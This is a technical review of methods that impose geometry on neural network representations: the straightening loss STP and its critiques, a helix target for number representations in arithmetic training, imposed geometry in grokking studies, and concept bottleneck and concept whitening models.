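The training program picks three random token positions s < r < t in a text and takes their last-layer vectors. The loss compares the step from s to r with the step from r to t:

L_STP = 1 − cos(h_r − h_s, h_t − h_r)

If the vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), both steps are (1, 0). Their cosine is 1, so the loss is 0. If the vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, so the loss is 1. A path that doubles back has the maximum loss of 2. The lengths of the steps don't affect the loss, so (0, 0), (1, 0) and (50, 0) also give a loss of 0.

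The program adds λ·L_STP to the usual next-word loss, and the best λ was usually between 0.01 and 0.08. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes all three vectors. The designer can start the sampling after the system prompt. In a multiple-choice question, the designer can skip the wrong options by taking one step inside the question and the other inside the correct answer.

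After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B, L_STP was about 1.4. A random walk in a space with many dimensions would average about 1, so this value fits poorly with Huang and colleagues' comparison to Brownian motion. Points scattered independently around a common centre would average about 1.5, because a step away from the centre is usually followed by a step back. With λ = 0.08, L_STP fell to 0.6 and the next-word loss hardly changed. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a turn of about 66 degrees, so the paths still bent a great deal.

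### What the argument from least action assumes

Huang and colleagues start from a fully trained network in which the text so far determines the next token. They write the text as one long vector z, with a separate block of coordinates for each token and zeros in the blocks still to come. Adding a token then means adding a vector:

z_{t+1} − z_t = g(z_t, t)

They replace these jumps with a continuous flow, dz = g(z, t) dt. By a standard theorem, if g is smooth enough, only one path leads from each starting point, so the paths from different prompts never meet. The continuous flow and the smoothness of g are assumptions.

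Huang and colleagues next borrow the principle of least action from physics. In its simplest form, a system moving between two states takes the path that minimises a quantity called the action, and for an object free of forces that path is a geodesic. They hypothesise that text obeys this principle, but do not define an action for text or show that training minimises one. They also assume that the surface is smooth, so that short stretches of a geodesic are nearly straight, and that the network is smooth enough to preserve this straightness in its representations.

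The text vector's path is never straight in this sense. Each new token fills its own block of coordinates, so any two successive steps are at right angles, and L_STP on the text vectors would be exactly 1 for every text. The representations could still follow straight paths, but the network would have to make them straight, and the argument contains no reason why it should.

A last-layer path also could not be straight over a whole sentence. The score of each possible next word is a dot product with the last-layer vector, so every score changes at a constant rate along a straight line. Once another word overtakes "the", "the" cannot regain the lead further along the line, but ordinary sentences use "the" repeatedly. The hypothesis allows for this because it is only that paths are locally straight. However, random positions can be far apart, and Huang and colleagues recommend a small λ to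 allow for bends.

### Straight sentences and concept directions

The LRH concerns how representations differ across texts, for example whether the change from singular to plural always has the same direction. The geodesic hypothesis concerns successive points within one text. Neither hypothesis implies the other. The hidden states of one sentence could move in a straight line along (1, 0) and those of another along (0, 1), with no shared direction for "plural". Conversely, making a noun plural could always add the same vector while the hidden states within every sentence zigzag.

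Huang and colleagues argue that word analogies follow from straight paths. If "Paris to France is Rome to Italy" lies along one line, the step from Paris to France is parallel to the step from Rome to Italy. But the step from France to Rome is also parallel to both, so the shared direction is not specific to the relation between a capital and its country. The steps need not have equal lengths either. A step also depends on context. In another of their examples, "France" moves the path towards "Paris" after "The capital of", but towards "French" after "The language of".

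### Fine-tuning with one-sixteenth of the data

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on six datasets. In NL-RX-SYNTH and NL-RX-TURK, the model turns English descriptions into regular expressions (search patterns for text). The other four cover school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (Spider), factual questions (NQ-Open) and choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag). The researchers also tested five other small models on one dataset each, as well as Llama models with three and eight billion parameters.

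Averaged over five runs, STP was more accurate than both baselines, ordinary fine-tuning and *LLM-JEPA*. LLM-JEPA is an earlier method from the same team that trains a model to predict the representation of one version of some content from that of another, for example code from its description.

For the data experiment, they trained on random fractions of NL-RX-SYNTH. Halving the data sharply reduced the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning but hardly affected that of STP. With one-sixteenth of the data, STP matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. The larger Llama models showed a similar trend. The team repeated the smaller datasets proportionally more often, so STP reduced the data needed but not the computation.

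Some patterns in NL-RX-SYNTH end in ".\*" and others in ".\*.\*", which mean the same thing. STP scored 88.5% on the first kind and 68.0% on the second, compared with 29.9% and 28.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Part of STP's advantage may therefore come from copying how the dataset writes its patterns rather than from finding a correct pattern.

The team attributes the gains to a better signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They consider the SNR intractable to measure directly, so they infer it from the accuracy. In their model, the number of examples needed is at least proportional to 1/log(1 + SNR). If that bound were tight, a sixteenfold saving would require raising 1 + SNR to its 16th power, for instance from 2 to 65,536. That seems unlikely, so the saving probably needs another explanation.

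They also compared several variants of the loss. Adding a trained linear map between the two steps lowered accuracy, as did including the instructions in the sampled text. Always starting from the first token lowered accuracy slightly, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.053). Variants that penalised the angles between consecutive tokens were the least accurate. This result fits poorly with the geodesic hypothesis, under which straightness should be most reliable over the shortest distances.

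Huang and colleagues say the data result violates the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical formula for how pretraining loss falls with more data. But they only tested fine-tuning, and the one-sixteenth figure comes from a single synthetic dataset. They did not test whether STP makes a model easier to interpret, for example by comparing probes or steering vectors before and after training. Straightening a path also doesn't produce a labelled axis that an analyst could inspect.

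### Straightening without a special loss

The idea of straight paths comes from neuroscience. In 2019, Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found evidence that human vision straightens the paths of natural videos, which makes the next moment easier to extrapolate. Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko reported in 2023 that language models also straighten the paths of text, most strongly in their middle layers.

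Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, confirmed this in Gemma-2-27B. Straightening peaked in layers 15–25, declined in the final layers and was much weaker for shuffled text. They suspect that the final layers have to bring the representations back towards the arrangement of the vocabulary. STP therefore rewards straightness at the end of the network, where pretraining has partly undone it.

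Hosseini and colleagues also gave the model sequences of words generated by random walks on a hidden grid. As the sequences grew longer, the model predicted neighbouring words better and its paths became straighter. With question-and-answer examples such as "Latvia" and "Riga", the paths became straighter over the repeated formatting but not over the answers. In a test with riddles, the paths over the answers became less straight after eight examples. Most of the STP experiments use question-and-answer tasks, so straightening may matter least for the answers, which determine the score.

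King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested a related loss in pretraining. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on 100 million tokens and penalised the angles between consecutive steps in layers 7 and 8. The paths became straighter, but validation loss stayed about the same. The model's predictions became slightly more certain on the sentences the team analysed, which were those whose paths had changed in the intended direction. Penalties in other layers consistently raised validation loss. They did not test STP itself, but they found no sign that straightening improves next-word prediction in pretraining.

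### Sampling reasoning steps

Neighbouring tokens may be the wrong units for a smooth path, because a single step in a proof can take dozens of them. Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, put a marker between the reasoning steps of 6,132 competition mathematics solutions and applied the STP formula to three consecutive markers. To measure straightness, Yuan predicted the next marker's vector by repeating the last step:

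ẑ_{k+1} = z_k + (z_k − z_{k−1})

The error is the squared distance to the true vector, divided by the true vector's squared length. The table gives this error for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Prediction error | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 68.8% |
| Next-word loss | 0.600 | 73.0% |
| Next-word loss and STP at random tokens | 0.226 | 66.9% |
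| Next-word loss and STP at consecutive steps | 0.006 | 73.0% |
| STP at consecutive steps only | 0.006 | 69.3% |

Sampling at steps made the error 168 times smaller than in the untrained model, while sampling random tokens made it only four times smaller. This comparison favours step sampling, because Yuan measured the error at the same points that step sampling trains. In a more independent check, the predicted and true vectors implied the same next token 93.4% of the time after step training, and 19.1% of the time without training.

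The straighter paths did not improve the answers, which were as accurate with the step loss as with ordinary fine-tuning. Using the smoothness of a path to detect mistakes in reasoning worked hardly better than chance. The paths were still not quite straight, since a small neural network that learned to correct the straight-line predictions reduced their error by a further factor of three to twelve in the step-trained models.

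The original random-token method lowered accuracy by 6.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This counts against the gain that Huang and colleagues reported, but the two experiments may differ in the strength of the loss. Yuan gives a weight of 1 for the step loss, whereas Huang and colleagues found that 0.005 worked best for GSM8K and that accuracy fell when λ was too high. If Yuan also used a weight of 1 for random tokens, the penalty may have been too strong. Yuan did not vary the amount of training data.

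### Direction and distance

In *ControlJEPA*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) object that STP controls the direction of a path but not how far it strays from the straight line between its endpoints. For example, the paths (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0), (0.2, 0.6), (2, 0) both turn by a right angle, so both have a loss of 1. But the middle point is 1 away from that line in the first path and 0.6 away in the second.

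The objection holds for absolute distances, because multiplying all the vectors by ten leaves L_STP unchanged. But the angle limits how far the path can stray from the straight line between its endpoints, relative to the distance between them. A path that turns by θ at its middle point can stray by at most ½·tan(θ/2) times that distance, and this limit goes to zero as the loss does.

ControlJEPA measures the deviation itself. It draws a line between the first and last points of a segment and computes V_t, the squared distance of point t from this line divided by the squared distance between the endpoints. The loss penalises violations of

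V_{t+1} ≤ γV_t + τ

If the condition holds at every step, V_t never exceeds τ/(1 − γ). For example, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1, so the path stays within about 32% of the distance between the endpoints.

Nguyen and colleagues do not want the path to be completely straight. They prove that the word scores at every position would then be mixtures of two fixed lists, which would severely limit what the model could write. In one experiment, tightening γ from 0.95 to 0.8 reduced accuracy from 86.8% to 28.7%.

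ControlJEPA was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both GSM8K and NQ-Open. It beat STP by about 6 points on GSM8K and 4 on NQ-Open, so STP beat ordinary fine-tuning by roughly 4 and 6 points, which supports the accuracy gain first reported for STP. ControlJEPA also matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset while using a fraction of the data. But Nguyen and colleagues followed the STP experiments closely, down to the random seeds, so their results are weak evidence about other experimental setups. They also tuned three settings for their own method and used published settings for the baselines.

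### An audit of 22 losses

Sengupta (2026), in *Representation Without Reward*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 22 auxiliary losses and found no reliable gain in accuracy on the two regular-expression datasets. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Many of the losses changed the geometry, for example by making paths less curved. A loss related to STP produced the largest accuracy gain, 2.5 points, but no gain remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

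The audit included a slightly different form of STP, which compares two separate steps between four positions in the answer. Sengupta measured only final accuracy and considers the results compatible with STP needing less data. They are harder to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' other reported finding, that STP improved accuracy on both datasets when they used all the data.

Sengupta contrasts these results with *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026), in which Ying Wang and colleagues straightened the paths of a model that predicts the effects of actions. A planner searches for suitable actions by following gradients through the predicted path, so the path's shape directly affects how easily it finds them. Straightening improved the planner's success at reaching goals by 20–60%. But a language model that always picks the most likely word uses its last-layer vector only to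 find the highest-scoring word, and a straighter path can leave that word unchanged.

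## A helix for numbers as a training target

The evidence that straight paths improve a language model's answers is mixed, and it is unclear why a model would need such paths. Numbers are a better test of imposed geometry, because language models use the arrangement of their number representations to do addition. Interpretability researchers found that this arrangement resembles a helix. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (November 2026), Yihuai Hong, Hanxi Ma and Chen Zhao made the helix a training target for models that had not yet learned addition.

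### How language models place numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded its vectors after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into repeating waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the position along the direction of greatest variation also rose roughly linearly with the number. A point that circles while it climbs traces a helix. The fitted formula combines one climbing direction with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

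Hong and colleagues use the same periods for their target. Each number x gets the angle 360° × x/T on the circle with period T, plus the coordinate x/100. The number 47 has these coordinates, before a rescaling that gives every coordinate the same spread:

| Part of the target | Angle for 47, without whole turns | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | −1 |
| Period 5 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) |
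| Period 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | 169.2° | (−0.98, 0.19) |
| Line | none | 0.47 |

Period 2 needs only one coordinate, because its sine is zero for every whole number. The circle with period 100 would be enough alone to distinguish the numbers below 100, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle with period 10, numbers ending in 7 and 8 are 36 degrees apart.

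On this helix, addition is rotation. To add 35 to 47, turn each circle by the angle for 35. The circle with period 10 turns by 180 degrees, from 252 to 72, which is the position of 2. The circle with period 100 turns by 126 degrees, from 169.2 to 295.2, which is the position of 82. The line coordinate rises from 0.47 to 0.82. For any two angles α and β,

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

If β is fixed, this is a linear function of the coordinates of α. When both numbers vary, the network has to multiply coordinates of one by coordinates of the other, so it needs a nonlinear step.

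To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem, ran GPT-J on it, replaced the new number's vector with the fitted helix point for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The helix raised the score by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's complete vector and 3.1 for a polynomial in the number a with the same number of terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. For division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, however, the vector's leading components worked better than the helix, so the models probably also represent numbers in ways that the helix leaves out.

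### CKA as a loss

A loss that pulls vectors towards a helix has to compare an eight-dimensional target with representations that have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hong and colleagues use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations among the items instead of their coordinates. Let each row of H be the model's vector for one number, and each row of F the target for the same number. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, compute

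K_H = HHᵀ and K_F = FFᵀ

Entry (i, j) of K_H is the dot product of the vectors for numbers i and j. CKA treats the two tables of dot products as long lists and takes the cosine between them:

CKA(H, F) = ⟨K_H, K_F⟩ / (‖K_H‖ ‖K_F‖)

The geometric loss is 1 − CKA, averaged over the chosen layers. It is zero when the two tables are proportional.

The loss stays the same if you shift, rotate or reflect all the vectors together, or scale them by the same factor, but it can change if you stretch them more in one direction than another. Suppose the target places four items at the corners of a square. If the model's vectors form a larger, tilted square with the items in the same order, the loss is 0. Stretching the square to twice its length along one diagonal gives a loss of about 0.14. Keeping the square but swapping two neighbouring items gives a loss of 0.5.

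The loss therefore fixes the helix's shape and each number's position on it, but where the helix lies in the model's space depends on training. An analyst still has to find the coordinates before reading them, which isn't necessary when a loss puts a concept on a chosen axis.

The team first tried a more obvious loss, which was low when a linear formula could recover the helix coordinates from the model's vectors. It had almost no effect on accuracy. With 90 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, a linear formula can fit any target, even one with the numbers in random order. So Kutluozen and colleagues' objection to linear probes also applies to training losses built on them.

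### Pretraining with little arithmetic

For the main experiment, Hong and colleagues pretrained small language models from scratch on 300 million tokens of web text. An addition problem with numbers up to 999 followed each stretch of text, which made arithmetic 2% of the tokens. They applied the helix loss in two layers, from 5% to 40% of the way through training, and added a circle with period 1,000 to cover the larger numbers. No test problem appeared in training, even with the two numbers swapped. They trained models with and without the loss, using the best learning rate for each kind.

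In models with 53 million parameters, the loss raised accuracy on the test problems from 18.4% to 69.9%. These figures are averages over all of training, so a model can score higher by learning sooner or by ending up more accurate. The table also gives results for larger models and for a setting in which 7% of the tokens were arithmetic.

| Parameters | 2% arithmetic, no helix | 2% arithmetic, helix | 7% arithmetic, no helix | 7% arithmetic, helix |
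|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% | 66.1% | 88.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% | 66.5% | 90.0% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% | 57.5% | 89.7% |
| 1.07 billion | not run | not run | 53.3% | 89.4% |

Each figure is an average of eight runs. In the 2% setting, the worst run with the helix beat the best run without it at every model size. With 7% arithmetic, the gain from the helix ranged from 22.8 to 36.1 points across nine sizes. It tended to grow with size because the models without the helix got worse as they got larger. They probably got worse because all sizes trained on the same 300 million tokens. When the largest model trained on 703 million tokens, its gain fell from 36.1 points to 13.0.

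More data also narrowed the gap in the smallest model. With four times as many tokens and 2% arithmetic, the averages were 68.7% without the helix and 85.1% with it, and every run without the helix eventually reached 90%. In this setting, the helix mainly makes the model learn sooner. When data is scarce, the model may learn addition within the budget only if it has the helix.

The shuffled control keeps the helix but assigns its points to the wrong numbers. At one fixed learning rate and with 2% arithmetic, the correct helix raised the average by 62.0 points and the shuffled one lowered it by 1.8. With 7% arithmetic, the correct helix raised it by 32.4 points and the shuffled one lowered it by 23.6. The gain therefore requires the right match between numbers and points. But a shuffled helix is a wrong geometry rather than a neutral one, so this control doesn't show how much a loss with no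 particular shape would help.

The helix did little harm to general language modelling. Hong and colleagues measured the effect in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of new text. The helix raised this number by 0.6–0.9% after 300 million tokens, and they could not detect a difference after 1.2 billion.

### What digit tokens already supply

The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) explains much of the gain. In these models every number up to 999 is a single token, so nothing in the input shows that 47 is 4 tens and 7 units, and the model has to learn place value from examples. With numbers split into digits, models without any geometric loss reached 90% accuracy on two-digit addition after 31 million tokens, compared with 205 million for whole-number tokens. This was about as fast as models using whole-number tokens and the best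 geometric loss. Adding a geometric loss to models with digit tokens helped little.

The exact shape of the target also made only a modest difference. A target with a separate circle for each digit averaged 84.9%, compared with 88.2% for the helix. A target copied from the number vectors of a trained model, OLMo-2-7B, gave 75–85% of the helix's gain. A designer who wants a model to learn addition quickly could therefore change the tokenizer instead of adding a geometric loss, which is more useful when the input cannot represent the structure explicitly.

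### Fine-tuning a partly trained model

Hong and colleagues could introduce the helix at different stages of learning because OLMo-2's developers published copies of the model from different points in its pretraining. The copy of the seven-billion-parameter model after 9 billion tokens could hardly add. They fine-tuned this copy on 7,000 two-digit addition problems. It reached 50% accuracy on new problems after 900 steps with the helix and 4,150 steps without. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was 99.9% with the helix and 61.9% without. Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 95% after 30 passes. Scores on four tests of general ability stayed within 0.7 points of the original model's.

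There are only 8,100 such problems, so the training set covered 86% of them. A harder version used numbers up to 999, where 7,000 training problems cover 0.7% of the possible problems. Final accuracy rose by 28.6 points, but almost all of the improvement was on sums of 1,000 or more, where it rose from 0.6% to 51.0%. On smaller sums, it rose only from 0.9% to 6.3%. The tokenizer splits sums of 1,000 or more so that the units digit is a separate token. The model had learned a general rule for the units digit, but it got the higher digits right about as often as it would have by copying the sum of the nearest training problem.

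### Geometry, timing and place

Hong and colleagues conclude that a geometric target helps most under three conditions, and they tested each one by changing one part of the method.

The geometry has to suit the computation. One altered version of the helix keeps its repeating waves but prevents a linear formula from separating numbers by their remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Training with it lowered accuracy slightly. A loss that rewards this linear separation without prescribing a shape gave 25–42% of the helix's gain. The complete helix did best, and adding noise to it steadily reduced the benefit.

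The helix does not suit multiplication. Adding 3 turns every point on the units circle by the same 108 degrees, but multiplying by 3 turns 1 by 72 degrees and 2 by 144. When the team fine-tuned one model on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, a shared helix raised scores on addition and subtraction by 12–21 points and lowered scores on multiplication by 11–12. They also tried a target based on logarithms, on which multiplication is closer to a constant shift, and others based on prime factors or separate digits. None improved multiplication in the format used for training. Using the helix only for the second number in addition and subtraction problems avoided most of the harm.

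The timing of the loss matters in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In one pretraining comparison, models reached 90% after 86 million tokens if the loss started 5% of the way through training, and after 126 million if it started at the first step. Starting at the first step also worsened language modelling more, by 0.064 bits per byte instead of 0.008. A likely reason is that the model has no useful number representations to arrange that early.

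In fine-tuning, the helix improved accuracy while the model was still learning the task but reduced it afterwards. Across four sizes of OLMo-2, the helix became harmful once a model could reach about 80% accuracy without it. Applying the helix loss only while accuracy on the training problems was below 50% removed most of this harm. This kept the full gain in an early copy of the model and reduced the drop in accuracy in a later one from 3.9 points to 0.5.

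The geometric arrangement of numbers, months and hours in OLMo-2-7B was not enough by itself for the model to step through them, as in "three months after March". The arrangement reached half its final strength within 21 billion tokens of pretraining, but the ability reached half its final level only after 84 to 210 billion tokens for numbers and 630 billion to 3.9 trillion for months and hours.

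The loss usually works best when applied to the numbers themselves. Applying the helix to the two numbers in each problem gave an average accuracy of 88.9%, and applying it to separate prompts that contained only a number gave 88.2%. In an experiment with two-digit numbers, putting a helix of the sum on the token that predicts the answer lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 31.9%, but a circle on the answer token helped in fine-tuning on weekdays and months. Applying the loss only to numbers in ordinary web text also worked. With 2% arithmetic, this raised average accuracy by 43.5 points in the model with 190 million parameters.

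### When the target contains the answers

Hong and colleagues next trained models towards six targets at once. The physical dimensions form a lattice, with each dimension given by a list of three exponents. For example, if the exponents are for length, mass and time, speed is (1, 0, −1). Cities and countries lie on a sphere, and the model has to pick which of two places is closer to a third. The torus and the grid are for sums of pairs of small numbers, written in made-up words. On the torus, each number returns to 0 after 5. The table gives results for the models with 53 million parameters, and its last column compares accuracy at the end of training.

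| Concept | Average without targets | Average with six targets | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 23.6% | 70.5% | +33.9 points |
| Physical dimensions | 47.3% | 81.2% | +30.7 |
| Cities | 86.3% | 92.6% | +3.7 |
| Countries | 89.3% | 95.1% | +3.7 |
| Torus | 63.0% | 85.0% | −3.0 |
| Grid | 41.0% | 60.6% | −1.6 |

The six losses did not noticeably interfere with one another. At 1.07 billion parameters, the average gains were 49.9 points for numbers and 45.0 for dimensions, and language modelling did not get worse on average. Keeping the losses on until the end of training removed the final deficits on the torus and the grid.

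For every concept except numbers, however, the target contains the answers. The cities' positions on the sphere, for example, determine whether Paris or Rome is closer to Tokyo, even if that question never appeared in training. These gains show that a model can learn to use information supplied through its geometry, but not that a helpful shape leads it to find the answers by itself.

The team also tested the helix on missing numbers, which were three-digit numbers removed from all arithmetic problems so that they appeared only in web text. On problems with missing numbers from 700 to 999, models without the helix answered at most about 11% correctly, while models with the helix on their input vectors answered 99% correctly. When the researchers gave a missing number the coordinates of another number, the model answered 94–99% of its problems as if it were that other number in seven of eight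 runs. The model thus took the number's value from the coordinates, which is good evidence that it computes with the imposed geometry. This matters for interpretability because someone who edits the coordinates can predict the new answer.

Training several targets together may make such edits more likely to affect other answers. Training with all six targets raised accuracy on dimensions by 13.5 points more than training with the dimensions target alone, apparently because dimensions and the torus shared a representation. Removing the subspace for the torus answers lowered accuracy on dimensions by 44 to 46 points in the jointly trained models, but by at most 5 points in models trained with only the dimensions target. The models with 505 million parameters did not show the extra gain from joint training.

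In the broadest test, the researchers fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from different points in its pretraining, on each of 36 kinds of concept, including colours, planets, musical notes, military ranks and animals. Among targets that did not encode the answers, only those for numbers and months gave robust gains, and each did so in only one of the two checkpoints. The loss moved the representations close to the target in every run (CKA of at least 0.91), so a model can take on the prescribed shape without answering better. This result does not rule out gains for the other concepts, because in many cases the model scored close to the minimum or maximum without the target, and the hand-made shapes were coarse.

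### Imposed geometry and grokking

Other researchers in 2026 imposed geometry to shorten the delay in *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later. The usual task is modular addition, for which small networks tend to arrange the numbers on circles rather than as a simplex. Because the task has a known solution and a network trains on it in minutes or hours, these researchers could run more controls than Hong and colleagues could.

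In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the sums modulo 97. Howe used the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues to pull together the representations of sums in the same group, and varied the grouping. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) added two more groupings. The table shows how many networks generalised within 50,000 passes through the data.

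| Problems in the same group | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 | none |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times, at the highest strength |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 | none |
| The pair (a, b) and (b, a) | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times |
| Same tens digits of a and of b | 1 of 15 | none |
| Random | 0 of 20 | none |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but a network can build that grouping from the same circles of numbers, and most runs still generalised. Grouping by tens digits is equally orderly but needs different features, and it blocked generalisation almost as much as random groups did. This agrees with the finding that the helix helps addition and harms multiplication. Grouping by the correct answer had mixed results. Eight of 30 runs failed to generalise in time, while every ordinary run succeeded. Using it for only the first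 2,000 passes worked better. All ten runs generalised, and the median speed-up was 2.7 times.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, built the constraint into the architecture by scaling every residual-stream vector to length one and fixing the length of the output weights. On addition modulo 113, the average time to generalise fell from 54,160 passes to about 2,400. Some of the original delay came from a low learning rate, since at a higher one the averages were 7,800 for the standard network and about 820 for the spherical network without weight decay. The constraint also sped up generalisation on multiplication modulo 113, where the non-zero numbers also form a cycle. But on a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, in which order matters, all 20 spherical networks failed to generalise, while 16 of 20 standard ones succeeded.

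### Which change causes the speed-up?

Yildirim's fastest design put vectors on a sphere, fixed the length of the output weights, multiplied the output scores by ten, started some inputs on circles and removed weight decay. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) separated the effects of these changes in a study of 960 runs. In one experiment, they tried all 16 combinations of the four changes other than the circular starting values. The table gives the average number of passes before a network trained with weight decay exceeded 95% accuracy on new problems.

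| Output weights of fixed length | Output scores multiplied by | Without the sphere | With the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| No | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

All ten runs succeeded except where the table shows otherwise. Networks without the sphere took 8 to 37 times as long, but many still generalised, so the sphere was not necessary. It was not sufficient either, because spherical networks succeeded only with weight decay, fixed-length output weights, or both. Circular starting values gave only a modest further improvement.

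Even the large gap in the table may not be an effect of geometry, because putting the last vector on a sphere also limits its length, and therefore the size of the output scores. Hampton and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They also found the complete design unreliable outside its original setting. It succeeded in one of ten runs on subtraction modulo 113, in none on addition modulo 59, and in none with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers. In two-layer networks it generalised sooner than the baseline but did not always continue to generalise. At the end of training, 20 of 25 runs were above 95%, compared with 23 of 25 for the baseline.

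Howe's experiments point to the overall size of the weights as another cause. The contrastive loss made the weights two to three times larger, which by itself tends to delay generalisation. When Howe held weight size constant at its best value, ordinary training was as fast as training with the correct grouping, though the grouping made training less sensitive to this setting. Increasing the size by ten units slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but slowed training with the grouping by a factor of only 1.22. Howe also copied the changing weight sizes of the grouped runs into ordinary training, and none of 15 runs generalised, so weight size cannot explain why the grouped runs did.

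Reducing the number of dimensions may be enough in some networks. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalised variation outside the strongest few directions without specifying where each number goes. On modular addition, the average time to generalise fell from about 362,000 training steps to 7,000. Very strong penalties could prevent generalisation, and starting the penalty after 2,000 to 4,000 steps worked better than starting earlier or later. Howe found instead that the earliest start was best. In a small replication by Hong and colleagues, a target made of five circles worked better the earlier it began, but a single circle helped only after the network had memorised the training data. The best starting time therefore seems to depend on the constraint.

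In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) argue that the geometry is mostly a consequence of generalisation. They propose that a network first memorises, then learns the symmetries of the task, such as a + b = b + a, and only then organises its representations into a tidy shape. They tested this with a loss that penalises different predictions for a + b and b + a, and for (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). Networks generalised sooner with this loss than with losses that favour few dimensions or smooth representations. Howe's success with pairs such as (a, b) and (b, a) fits this account. But Hwang and Park did not test a geometric loss that prescribes a circle or helix, so their results do not show that symmetry losses would beat a geometric target matched to the task.

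Poor tuning of the baseline could also produce an apparent speed-up. Kim's *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation* compared five training methods with 20 runs each. After tuning, all five generalised after a median of about 100 passes, even though their weight matrices differed widely in how evenly they acted in different directions. Hong and colleagues partly addressed this objection in their main pretraining experiments by choosing the best learning rate for models with and without the helix. They did not tune other settings, such as weight decay, which had a large effect in the grokking experiments.

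## Named concepts built into a layer, from concept whitening to Steerling-8B

Some designs, unlike the helix loss, give each concept its own named unit or vector in a chosen layer. An analyst then knows where to look for a concept, but still has to check whether the unit or vector represents only the concept it is named after.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network in two. The first part, g, turns an image into one score per concept, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts are ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

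- An independent bottleneck trains g to predict the concept labels and f to predict the answer from the true labels. At test time, f has to work with g's predictions.
- A sequential bottleneck trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions.
- A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once on L_task + λ·L_concept, so the task can also influence the concept scores.

They also ran tests on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The table gives the errors, as root mean square error for the x-rays. The standard network trains without concept labels, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

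| Training | Knee severity | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck model was no less accurate than the standard model on the x-rays, but it was 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate on the birds. The bottleneck lets people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that score, and f computes a new answer. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the standard model. They also report that bottleneck models can be more robust when test images differ from the training images.

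The bird data suit the method unusually well. The team used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a correct list of attributes largely identifies the species.

### Rotating the axes towards concepts

Concept whitening arranges a layer around named concepts without forcing the answer to pass through them. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, start by whitening the layer's vectors, much as Park and colleagues later did with word vectors:

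ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here μ is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix. After this step, the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. Any rotation preserves both properties, which leaves the designer free to choose one. Chen and colleagues collect example images for each concept, compute their average whitened vector mⱼ, and look for perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … that maximise

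Σⱼ qⱼ · mⱼ

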